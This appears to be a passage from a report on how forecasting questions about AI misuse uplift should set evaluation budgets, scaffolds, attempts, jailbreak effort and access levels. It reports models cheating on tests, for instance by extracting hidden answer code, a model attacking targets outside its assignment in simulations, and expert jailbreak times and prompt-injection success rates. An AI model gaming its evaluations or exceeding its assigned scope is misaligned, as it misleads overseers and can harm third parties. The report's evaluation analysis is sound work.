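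On the institute's short cyber tasks, success rates rose steadily as the token cap increased. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some of those took up to 50 million. On two software benchmarks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

The effect on time horizons was larger. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models it was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A forecasting question with a threshold of eight hours would therefore resolve NO at the lower cap and YES at the higher one for the same models.

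The cap also affected the measured rate of progress, because newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that pace also held for the past year's models, a 60% steeper trend would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months. Forecasters who extrapolate from low-cap results to a question with a high cap will underestimate both the starting level and the rate of progress.

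A low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 of its own cyber tasks and found that the fewest tokens any model needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person needed. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round numbers rise faster than the task time does, so they are too imprecise for setting a cap.

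An earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, gives a more useful rule. In its March 2026 results, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. At that rate, the model would score 17.5% with 10 million tokens and need about 26 million to reach 25%. If a question's threshold were 25%, any cap below about 26 million tokens would produce a NO.

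Attackers can afford budgets of this size. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Righetti's range for small groups starts at $10,000, which would pay for more than 160 runs even at $60 each. Testing costs more because a reliable score needs many tasks and several runs of each. Running 78 tasks ten times each at $10 a run would cost $7,800, which is still modest for a public institute.

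Extra compute doesn't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, which covers healthcare, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks this is because more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model can't check its answer to a written virology question this way, so a token cap probably matters less for the VCT than for a hacking test. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that gains at high budgets may not continue on all software tasks.

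### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

A tester can measure the effect of a token cap just by changing it. Prompts, tools and scaffolds have to be designed, and two teams that spend the same number of hours on them may get different scores. The AI Security Institute published its elicitation protocol in July 2025 to make such experiments easier to reproduce and compare. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

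Under the protocol, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then improve the prompts and scaffold by fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying prompting techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, until they run out of promising ones. They also guard against data leakage and allow for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they score. Finally, they report the results in a common format, including the techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

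*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR separates tuning from scoring. METR staff first try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and correct spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process involves about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks.

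Without that separation, a tester can mistake luck for elicitation. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance on every task. The best of the 20 will score about 65% on average, by chance. If the tester reports that result, a question with a threshold of 60% resolves YES. On 40 new tasks, the winning prompt would score about 50%.

An attacker who wants to break into one particular system has no reason to hold tasks back for testing. They can keep adjusting the scaffold until it works on that system, even if it fails everywhere else. But a test score has to represent performance on targets that nobody has tried yet. The clause should therefore require the tester to finalise the prompts and scaffold before running the scored tasks, while letting the model adapt freely within each run.

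### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran the same model in two harnesses (its word for scaffolds), so the results cleanly measure the effect of scaffolding, though not on hazardous capability. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction).

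ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, here rounded to the nearest $1,000, for OpenAI's September 2026 model:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
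| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is even wider when both harnesses use the high setting. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning. The better harness was also cheaper, so a dollar cap doesn't necessarily hold scores down. A cap of $20,000 for the whole test would exclude all six Standard runs but allow four of the six Provider Adapter runs.

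More reasoning did not always help. In the Standard harness, the low reasoning setting scored about half as high as no reasoning. A clause that requires one setting could miss the model's best performance, so it is safer to let the tester choose among all settings within the budget.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score rose to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's results for Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

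News coverage then mixed results from the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels. A forecasting question that specifies only "the ARC-AGI-3 score" would leave the resolver to choose between the two.

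Outsiders can build harnesses too. Strands Agents claims that its own open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from the 30.16% that ARC Prize reported to 99.95%. The two scores are comparable only if they cover the same games.

The Provider Adapter depends on features of OpenAI's service, including stored reasoning that the tester can't see, so an outside tester can't fully rebuild it if OpenAI withdraws those features. In principle, a developer could lower the score outsiders reach through the public interface by withdrawing a feature, without adding a refusal or changing the weights. Whether that counts as a mitigation depends on the access level the clause specifies.

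### A cap in dollars

FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The benchmark doesn't test hazardous capability either. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model one attempt per conjecture and stopped each attempt at $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever came first. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the four other models solved none.

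Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. The cheapest solutions to the three additional ones cost $363, $405 and $617, so a cap about twice as high would have covered each of them. But Astra solved two of the three in only one of three attempts each, and all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

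Two solutions out of 68 is 3% and five is 7%, so the resolution of a forecasting question with a 5% threshold would depend on whether the extra attempts counted. Adamczewski and Bloom leave them out of the score because the budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied.

The count of two solved conjectures depends on which prices are used. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices before the run, so the software metered it at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached $300 on the meter had cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score because it had really cost $405. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, because Astra could see the meter and paced its work by it. The meter still showed about $140 left when Astra had really spent $300.

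A cap in tokens avoids this problem, but tokens from different models can have very different prices. A cap in dollars is closer to what limits an attacker, but the clause should name the price list and its date, because a later price cut would let the same model use more tokens under the same cap.

The benchmark also shows why a resolver has to separate scores under the cap from solutions found in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, but only Epoch's official runs count towards a model's score. Published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Epoch can remove those conjectures from later comparisons, and a long-running forecasting question on any public benchmark needs a similar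 rule.

### When a model cheats

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different time horizons from the same runs. METR's 50% horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. On some tasks the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

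| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it regards its task suite as unreliable above 16 hours. The suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but METR uses it to measure general ability in software work, not the hazardous capabilities that uplift questions concern. Discarding the attempts wasn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

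A virology test should clearly count cheating as failure, because a model that finds the answer key has not demonstrated any skill in virology. The case is weaker in cybersecurity, where breaking into the test's scoring system is itself hacking, and an attacker might be able to use that skill against a real target. Even so, the test software may have an unusual weakness that the intended target lacks, and a score that includes such successes no longer measures the tasks the test's makers chose. The resolver should count them as failures but ask the tester to also publish the score that counts them as successes. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, forecasters can see that the scoring rule decided the answer.

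AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. A tester who adds "do your own work" to the prompt may therefore get a different score, even under the same rule for cheating.

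METR has since revised its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A question about "METR's time horizon" should name the version of the task suite, because otherwise the tasks could change while the question is open.

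### The arithmetic of attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40% in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 90% in 45. A model that usually fails on a single try can therefore pass a 35% threshold if the clause counts the best of ten.

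The formula applies to one task at a time, so to predict a best-of-ten score, a forecaster needs the success rate on each task, not just the average. An average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, in which case ten tries still give 5%. Real results fall between that case and equal success rates on every task. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. In the Erdős runs, Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it never solved most of the others despite repeated attempts.

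Published cyber scores sometimes combine several attempts. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). If attempts at each task are independent, the single-attempt score could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%. A forecasting question that allows one attempt and sets an 80% threshold could not be resolved from that figure.

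Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which ones succeeded, which is usually much easier in cybersecurity than in virology. Irregular's measure of cost per success divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and it can quantify that difference if the total includes the cost of checking. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 5% of runs, and each run costs $10. If checking is almost free, a success costs $200 on average. This assumes that the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software, since repeated failures against a live system might alert its defenders.

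In another example, with invented figures, a model gives correct advice on a virology problem 5% of the time. Each answer costs $1, but testing it costs $2,000 and takes three weeks of laboratory work. An attacker would need 20 tests on average, which would take 60 weeks if run one at a time. The total cost would be about $40,000, nearly all of it for testing. By Righetti's rough halving rule, only about 7% of attackers would persist that long.

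Multiple-choice tests add another distortion, because someone guessing at random among five options will pick the right one at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. The tester can identify the correct guess using the answer key, which an attacker lacks.

An attacker could still use a selection rule that needs no answer key, such as taking the model's most common answer. Suppose the model chooses the right option 60% of the time and the same wrong option otherwise. The majority of 11 tries will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 25%, because it favors the answer the model gives most often.

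Repeated attempts also make refusals less effective. If a model randomly declined 90% of requests, it would answer at least once in ten tries 65% of the time, and anyone can recognise a refusal and try again. The real effect is probably smaller, because models tend to decline some questions consistently and developers can suspend users who keep asking. But a tester who counts the first answer that isn't a refusal may give the model a much higher deployed score than one who allows a single try. A clause for the public product should specify whether refused attempts count towards the limit.

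### The limits a clause has to set

Given these results, a question writer has seven choices to make: what the token or dollar budget per task is, what tools and internet access the model gets, whose scaffold counts, whether later scaffolds count, how many attempts the model gets, how an answer is selected, and how cheating is treated.

Scaffolds built after a model's release can raise its best score. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an open mathematical problem that two people first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve. Epoch then reproduced the result in its own scaffold and found that three other existing models could solve the problem at least some of the time. A question about what attackers can do by its closing date should count any scaffold available by then. A question about the progress of models works better with one fixed scaffold, so that a jump in the score reflects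 the model.

If the clause allows any scaffold, the scaffold's makers can build the solution into it. A hacking scaffold with a ready-made exploit for the test's target would score well even with a weak model. The clause can exclude scaffolds that contain answers or steps specific to the scored tasks, and it can require the tester to run an older model in the same scaffold for comparison.

Internet access needs similar care. Adamczewski and Bloom cut their models off from the network but gave them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, so the models could consult existing work without finding newly published solutions. The experts who took the VCT could use the internet, so a question that compares a model with them should probably allow search too, provided the tester blocks pages that contain the test's answers.

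The suitable settings differ between a written virology test and a test of working exploits:

| Allowance | Virology multiple-choice test | Cyber exploit test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or dollars per task | Any reasoning setting; tester reports tokens used | At least 50 million tokens, or a dollar cap with a dated price list |
| Tools and internet | Search, with the test's answers blocked | Command line and common security tools, inside a closed network |
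| Whose scaffold | One standard scaffold for all models | Any scaffold without task-specific answers, including the developer's |
| Scaffolds built after release | Count if available by the closing date | Count if available by the closing date |
| Attempts | One per question, averaged over several full runs | Ten or more per task |
| Selection rule | None, or a majority vote | Any success that the attacker could confirm |
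| Cheating | Failure | Failure, with the alternative score published |

The figure of 50 million tokens will soon be outdated, because the latest models AISI tested already reached higher scores with more than 100 million. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A forecasting question could similarly accept a score below the threshold as evidence for NO only if doubling the token budget had raised the score by less than, say, one percentage point. This would cost more than testing with a fixed cap, and if a model's score kept rising, the question might never get a valid NO, so the question writer would still need to set a maximum budget, based on what the attacker could spend.

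## Tests of deployed safeguards: jailbreak effort and access level

More tokens and better scaffolding raise a score only if the model attempts the task and no filter stops it. With a public product, the tester may first have to get past the safeguards. A clause can cap jailbreaking effort, as it caps GPU-hours, or require a version of the model that needs no jailbreak.

### One answer or a whole test

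A tester who gets one forbidden answer out of a chatbot has found a flaw in its safeguards but has hardly changed its benchmark score, since each question on the VCT counts for 0.3 percentage points. To raise the score noticeably, the tester needs what AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests to the same model.

The invented chatbot from the opening example scores 36% instead of 54% because it declines a third of the questions. If the threshold is 50%, a bypass has to unlock 78% of the declined questions to reach it, assuming the model answers them as accurately as the others. A bypass that unlocks 89% would raise the score to 52%. But if it also made the model's answers worse, so that only 45% of the unlocked questions were answered correctly, the score would be 49%.

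AISI found that the forbidden information it extracted with its general bypasses was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give, so a good bypass probably reduces accuracy only slightly. The resolver still needs a full run of the benchmark with the bypass in place, because a report that the bypass "works 89% of the time" is not a benchmark score.

In a long cyber task, the bypass has to keep working for many steps. If a filter let through 95% of suspicious steps and ended the run at the first one it caught, the model would get through 50 such steps about 8% of the time.

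Some evaluators test models that still refuse questions, then adjust the scores to account for the refusals. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge. OpenAI also reports an upper bound of 90%, which counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as a success. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refused or incomplete ones. SecureBio's method, which excludes refused questions, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

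OpenAI's threshold for that test is 80%, taken from a panel of experts. A forecasting question with the same threshold would resolve NO if refusals counted as wrong answers and YES under either correction, even though nobody had bypassed the safeguards. If a clause caps jailbreak effort, the simplest rule is to score a test question as wrong when the tester can't get an answer within the allowance. Corrections for refusals are better suited to forecasting questions about the underlying capability, and testing a version of the model with safeguards off answers those more directly.

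### How long experts needed

AISI had found a general bypass for every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025. Its experts needed anywhere from minutes to more than seven hours. AISI does not name the models.

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes for the earlier model | Over 7 hours for the later one |
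| Two types of request to one model | 10 minutes for non-biological misuse | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Two types of access | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

AISI describes the first comparison as a 40-fold increase in expert effort, but the two times measure different work. For the earlier model, the expert only had to find and apply a public bypass, which succeeded on 98% of requests. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new one, which succeeded on 89%. The ten minutes for the earlier model exclude the time spent discovering the bypass, so the strength of the safeguards may have risen by much less than a factor of 40.

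A clause that allowed one expert 40 hours would almost certainly have covered every jailbreak time in the table, so the safeguards would have had little chance of keeping an answer at NO. With a one-hour limit, they could have done so for biological requests to the better-defended models, but not for the other cases. These figures suggest that safeguards are unlikely to decide a question that allows several days of effort.

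These results also come from specialists whose job is to break safeguards. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took seven hours. It adds that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Forecasters can't assume that the next model will be harder to bypass just because it is more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The work a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more, and companies concentrate that work on particular products and subjects. Biology is one of the best defended subjects, so a forecaster who uses biology figures for a cyber question may overestimate the effort needed to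 bypass safeguards.

### Choosing a unit

AISI measures jailbreak effort in expert hours, which are easy to compare with an attacker's circumstances. But testers differ in how much they can do in an hour, so the clause has to describe the tester, for example as "a professional safeguard tester with no inside knowledge of the defences", and specify how many people may work at once. The resolver also has to trust the tester's timesheet, which should include time spent on failed approaches.

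Counting the time spent on failed approaches matters more for jailbreaks than for fine-tuning. A fine-tuning run takes about the same resources each time, whereas nearly all the effort in a jailbreak goes into finding it, and using it takes minutes. If the clause counts only the time spent on the successful approach, almost any bypass will fit within the limit.

Queries are easier to verify because the developer's servers can log them, and they suit automated attacks, which use few human hours. OpenAI tests its models with attacker models and reports how often the defence holds as the number of attempts grows. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if none of them gets unsafe help. This resembles the best-of-n rule for capability tests, except that here extra attempts make it harder for the model to pass.

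The security company Gray Swan produced results in a similar form when it tested Astra against prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file is written to turn an AI agent against its user. Prompt injection isn't uplift, but the format would suit an uplift question. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A question with a 10% threshold and no stated number of attempts could resolve either way for Sol, because a single attempt would give a much lower rate.

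A query limit fails to account for thinking time. A skilled tester might spend a day planning five queries, while a novice sends 500 variations of a bad idea. The clause should also specify whether the limit applies to messages or whole conversations, because OpenAI's more demanding tests let the attacker adjust its approach over several turns.

A limit on accounts reflects another obstacle for attackers, since developers ban people who keep making suspicious requests. But it may restrict a benchmark run more than an attacker. If a developer bans an account after 40 flagged requests, a tester running the VCT on a model that flags a third of the questions would trigger about 107 flags and need three accounts. An attacker who wanted ten particular answers might need only one. Testers who have the developer's permission may be exempt from bans, in which case their results would understate the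 obstacle that bans pose to attackers.

Two accounts with the same subscription may get different refusals, because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. A tester's early questions could therefore get the account flagged and lower the score on later ones. If the clause is about a new customer, the tester should start from an unflagged account and report any restriction OpenAI imposes during the run.

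Converting expert time to dollars allows comparison with the other parts of the budget. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, well below the $10,000 at the bottom of Righetti's range for small groups. But the attacker would have to find a willing expert, and the dollar figure leaves out the risk of advertising for one.

Effort in an attack by people is probably best measured in expert hours at a stated skill level, with upper limits on queries and accounts. For an automated attack, queries and dollars are more informative. In both cases, the tester should publish the hours, queries, accounts and dollars if possible, so that forecasters can see which limit decided the result.

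### Hours in a bounty programme

Some developers also pay outsiders who find and report bypasses. AISI mentions these bounty programmes as a way to identify common attacks that are spreading online. The programmes can involve many more people than a company's own test team, but the participants' total hours are hard to convert into an elicitation budget.

Suppose 200 people each spend 15 hours on a bounty and nobody finds a general bypass. The organiser can truthfully report 3,000 hours without a success, but many participants will have tried the same obvious ideas. If the bypass takes one person 40 hours of connected work, the programme could run for years without anyone finding it. The result is much stronger evidence for a NO on a question with a 15-hour limit than on one with a 100-hour limit.

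Now suppose one participant succeeds after five hours, but the programme took almost 3,000 hours in total to produce that one success. A clause with a ten-hour limit would resolve YES if it counts the winner's time and NO if it counts total time per success, so the question writer has to choose between them. The winner's time is appropriate if the bypass will become public, because later attackers can copy it. If the bypass stays secret and the developer fixes the flaw, total time per success is a fairer estimate of what the next attacker would face, because an attacker working alone could not count on succeeding as quickly as the winner did.

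Skilled people may ignore a small bounty, and someone who can sell a bypass to criminals may not report it. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weaker evidence for a NO than the same number of hours of failed attempts by a paid team that has to account for its work.

### Patches, bans and published bypasses

Measurements of jailbreak effort go out of date unusually quickly. A bypass takes little effort once somebody publishes it, and it may stop working when the developer fixes the flaw. Fine-tuning results for a fixed set of weights don't go out of date in this way, because the developer can't change copies that other people already have.

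Suppose a clause allows ten expert hours. On 1 March, a specialist finds a general bypass after 30 hours, so the evidence points to NO. The specialist publishes it on 10 March, and anyone can then apply it in ten minutes. The developer fixes the flaw on 20 March. A test on 15 March would give YES, while one on 25 March might give NO, even if the product kept the same name.

Testing speeds up this cycle. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company worked with the American and British government institutes to attack its biological safeguards, and received rapid feedback so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. For Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that the model now resisted them. Such fixes are good safety practice, but they mean a resolver often can't repeat a successful test a month later.

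Old attacks also make a new model look better than earlier ones. OpenAI built one of its fixed test sets from prompts designed to defeat its earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do worse. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not only learnt to resist familiar attacks. A high refusal rate on such a set still isn't enough to resolve a question NO, because a new attack might succeed.

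The clause therefore has to fix three things.

- **The test date.** "At any time before the deadline" resolves YES if a bypass worked for two days in March. "On 1 December" ignores that episode. The first wording suits a question about whether attackers ever had an opportunity, and the second suits a question about the state of the safeguards.
- **The version.** A model's name isn't enough, because the developer can update the classifiers without changing it. The tester should record the model identifier, the product, the account type and the dates of the run.
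- **Known bypasses.** If the question concerns attackers, public bypasses should count, and the tester should be charged only for the time needed to find and apply them. A question about how hard it is to discover a new flaw should exclude them.

Unless the clause requires a fresh start, a team could spend 200 hours privately finding a bypass before the question opens and then report only ten minutes of effort. The simplest remedy is to count all the team's work on that model, including work done before the opening date.

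The resolver needs the benchmark score, the effort spent, the dates and versions, and confirmation from the developer or an independent body that the bypass worked. No one has to publish the method, and the tester can report the flaw privately. A later fix need not affect the resolution.

### GPT-6 Astra at four access levels

Access level can make jailbreak effort irrelevant. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. But it also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for vetted users who need fewer restrictions, and some outside evaluators get versions without the usual filters.

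Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK's AISI tested the model with its cyber classifiers turned off and used other language models to simulate the whole environment (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

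The 29.2% figure measures how often Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. A resolver would be wrong to treat it as a cyber capability score, because a more obedient model with the same skill would have scored lower. The environment was also fully simulated, and AISI warned that the model might have behaved differently after noticing this. The result provides little evidence about how much Astra would help a human attacker.

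AISI's later capability test suits an uplift question much better. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that, with the cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra took over the target part of the network in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's median run at 42.6 hours and $429.

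An example question is whether GPT-6 Astra can solve Zero Energy in at least half of its runs, at a median cost of at most $1,000, by the end of 2026.

| Access level | What the evidence shows | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | AISI's results do not apply with safeguards on; OpenAI designed the safeguards to block such attacks | NO if they hold throughout the allowed jailbreak effort |
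| Vetted access | Depends on which restrictions OpenAI relaxes for the tester | Unclear until somebody runs the test |
| Safeguards-off version | 11 successes in 11 completed runs, median cost $429 | YES |
| Weights | The holder could switch off the filters, but would need suitable hardware | Probably YES, if running the model costs no more than $1,000 |

The safeguards-off result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. The result in public deployment is much less certain, because a jailbreak would have to keep working through a run of roughly 40 hours. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

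The test conditions are open to dispute even with the safeguards off. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, that no security team was responding, and that one important Windows protection was switched off. AISI plans to correct the starting position in future versions. A question that names Zero Energy should therefore specify the December 2026 version, because a corrected network could change the answer from YES to NO even if the model stayed the same.

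"Safeguards off" also needs a definition. AISI's *Incident Report* on an earlier cyber test refers to "some safety filters disabled", which could leave the model's trained refusals in place. The models tested included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Products with those names exist, but Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* notes that neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used. If a clause requires "a commercially available model", the resolver has to check the configuration as well as the name.

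A question about OpenAI's own rating would avoid these distinctions, since Astra is Critical whatever the public safeguards do.

### If the weights become available

If OpenAI released Astra's weights, people could run the model without its safeguards, and the public and safeguards-off answers would soon converge. OpenAI could no longer patch the model, as AISI points out for open-weight models in general, so a later improvement to OpenAI's classifiers could not turn the answer back to NO. The 20 minutes AISI's experts needed for an open-weight model would be more relevant than the hours they spent on closed ones.

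Theft would have a similar effect for the thief but might not change how the question resolves. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints to reduce this risk. If someone stole a checkpoint and kept it private, the public product would still refuse, published scores would stay the same, and the question would probably still resolve NO. The question writer could count stolen weights only once they are publicly available, which the resolver could check. This rule would miss the danger from a private theft, but no benchmark question is likely to capture that.

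Another company's open-weight model could also settle a question that covers "any AI model". In July 2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. At the newer lag, open models would match Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects comparable open models during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

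OpenAI's safeguards could therefore decide the answer to a question that closes in December 2026, but probably not to one that closes in December 2027 and accepts any model, however good the safeguards are. AISI argues that strong safeguards on leading models are still worthwhile because they give defenders time to prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available. Two questions with the same test and threshold could measure that delay, one on when a safeguards-off model first passes and the other on when a model first passes at an access level open to everyone.

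## Trials with human participants and surveys of forecasters

Most of the scores discussed so far come from professional testers, who know how to get good answers out of a model. In a trial with human participants, novices do much of the elicitation, deciding what to ask, which answers to trust and when to try something else. An uplift question that resolves on a trial therefore has an elicitation budget even if its criteria don't specify one. The organisers set it when they choose the models, the time limit and the amount of training.

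A trial also measures average performance across people with different skills, whereas S is the best score that any procedure within a budget can reach. Most participants will use the model less well than an expert could, so the result is better evidence of what a typical novice gets from AI than of the worst case.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that use harmless materials but resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic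 sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered or raised the success rate substantially.

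AI seems to have helped more with the earlier stages. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and some harm.

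An uplift question based on this trial could have resolved either way, depending on which result its criteria used. "Significantly" here means a P value below 0.05, the trial's standard.

| Criterion | Result with AI and without | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly more people complete the core tasks with AI | 5.2% and 6.6% | NO |
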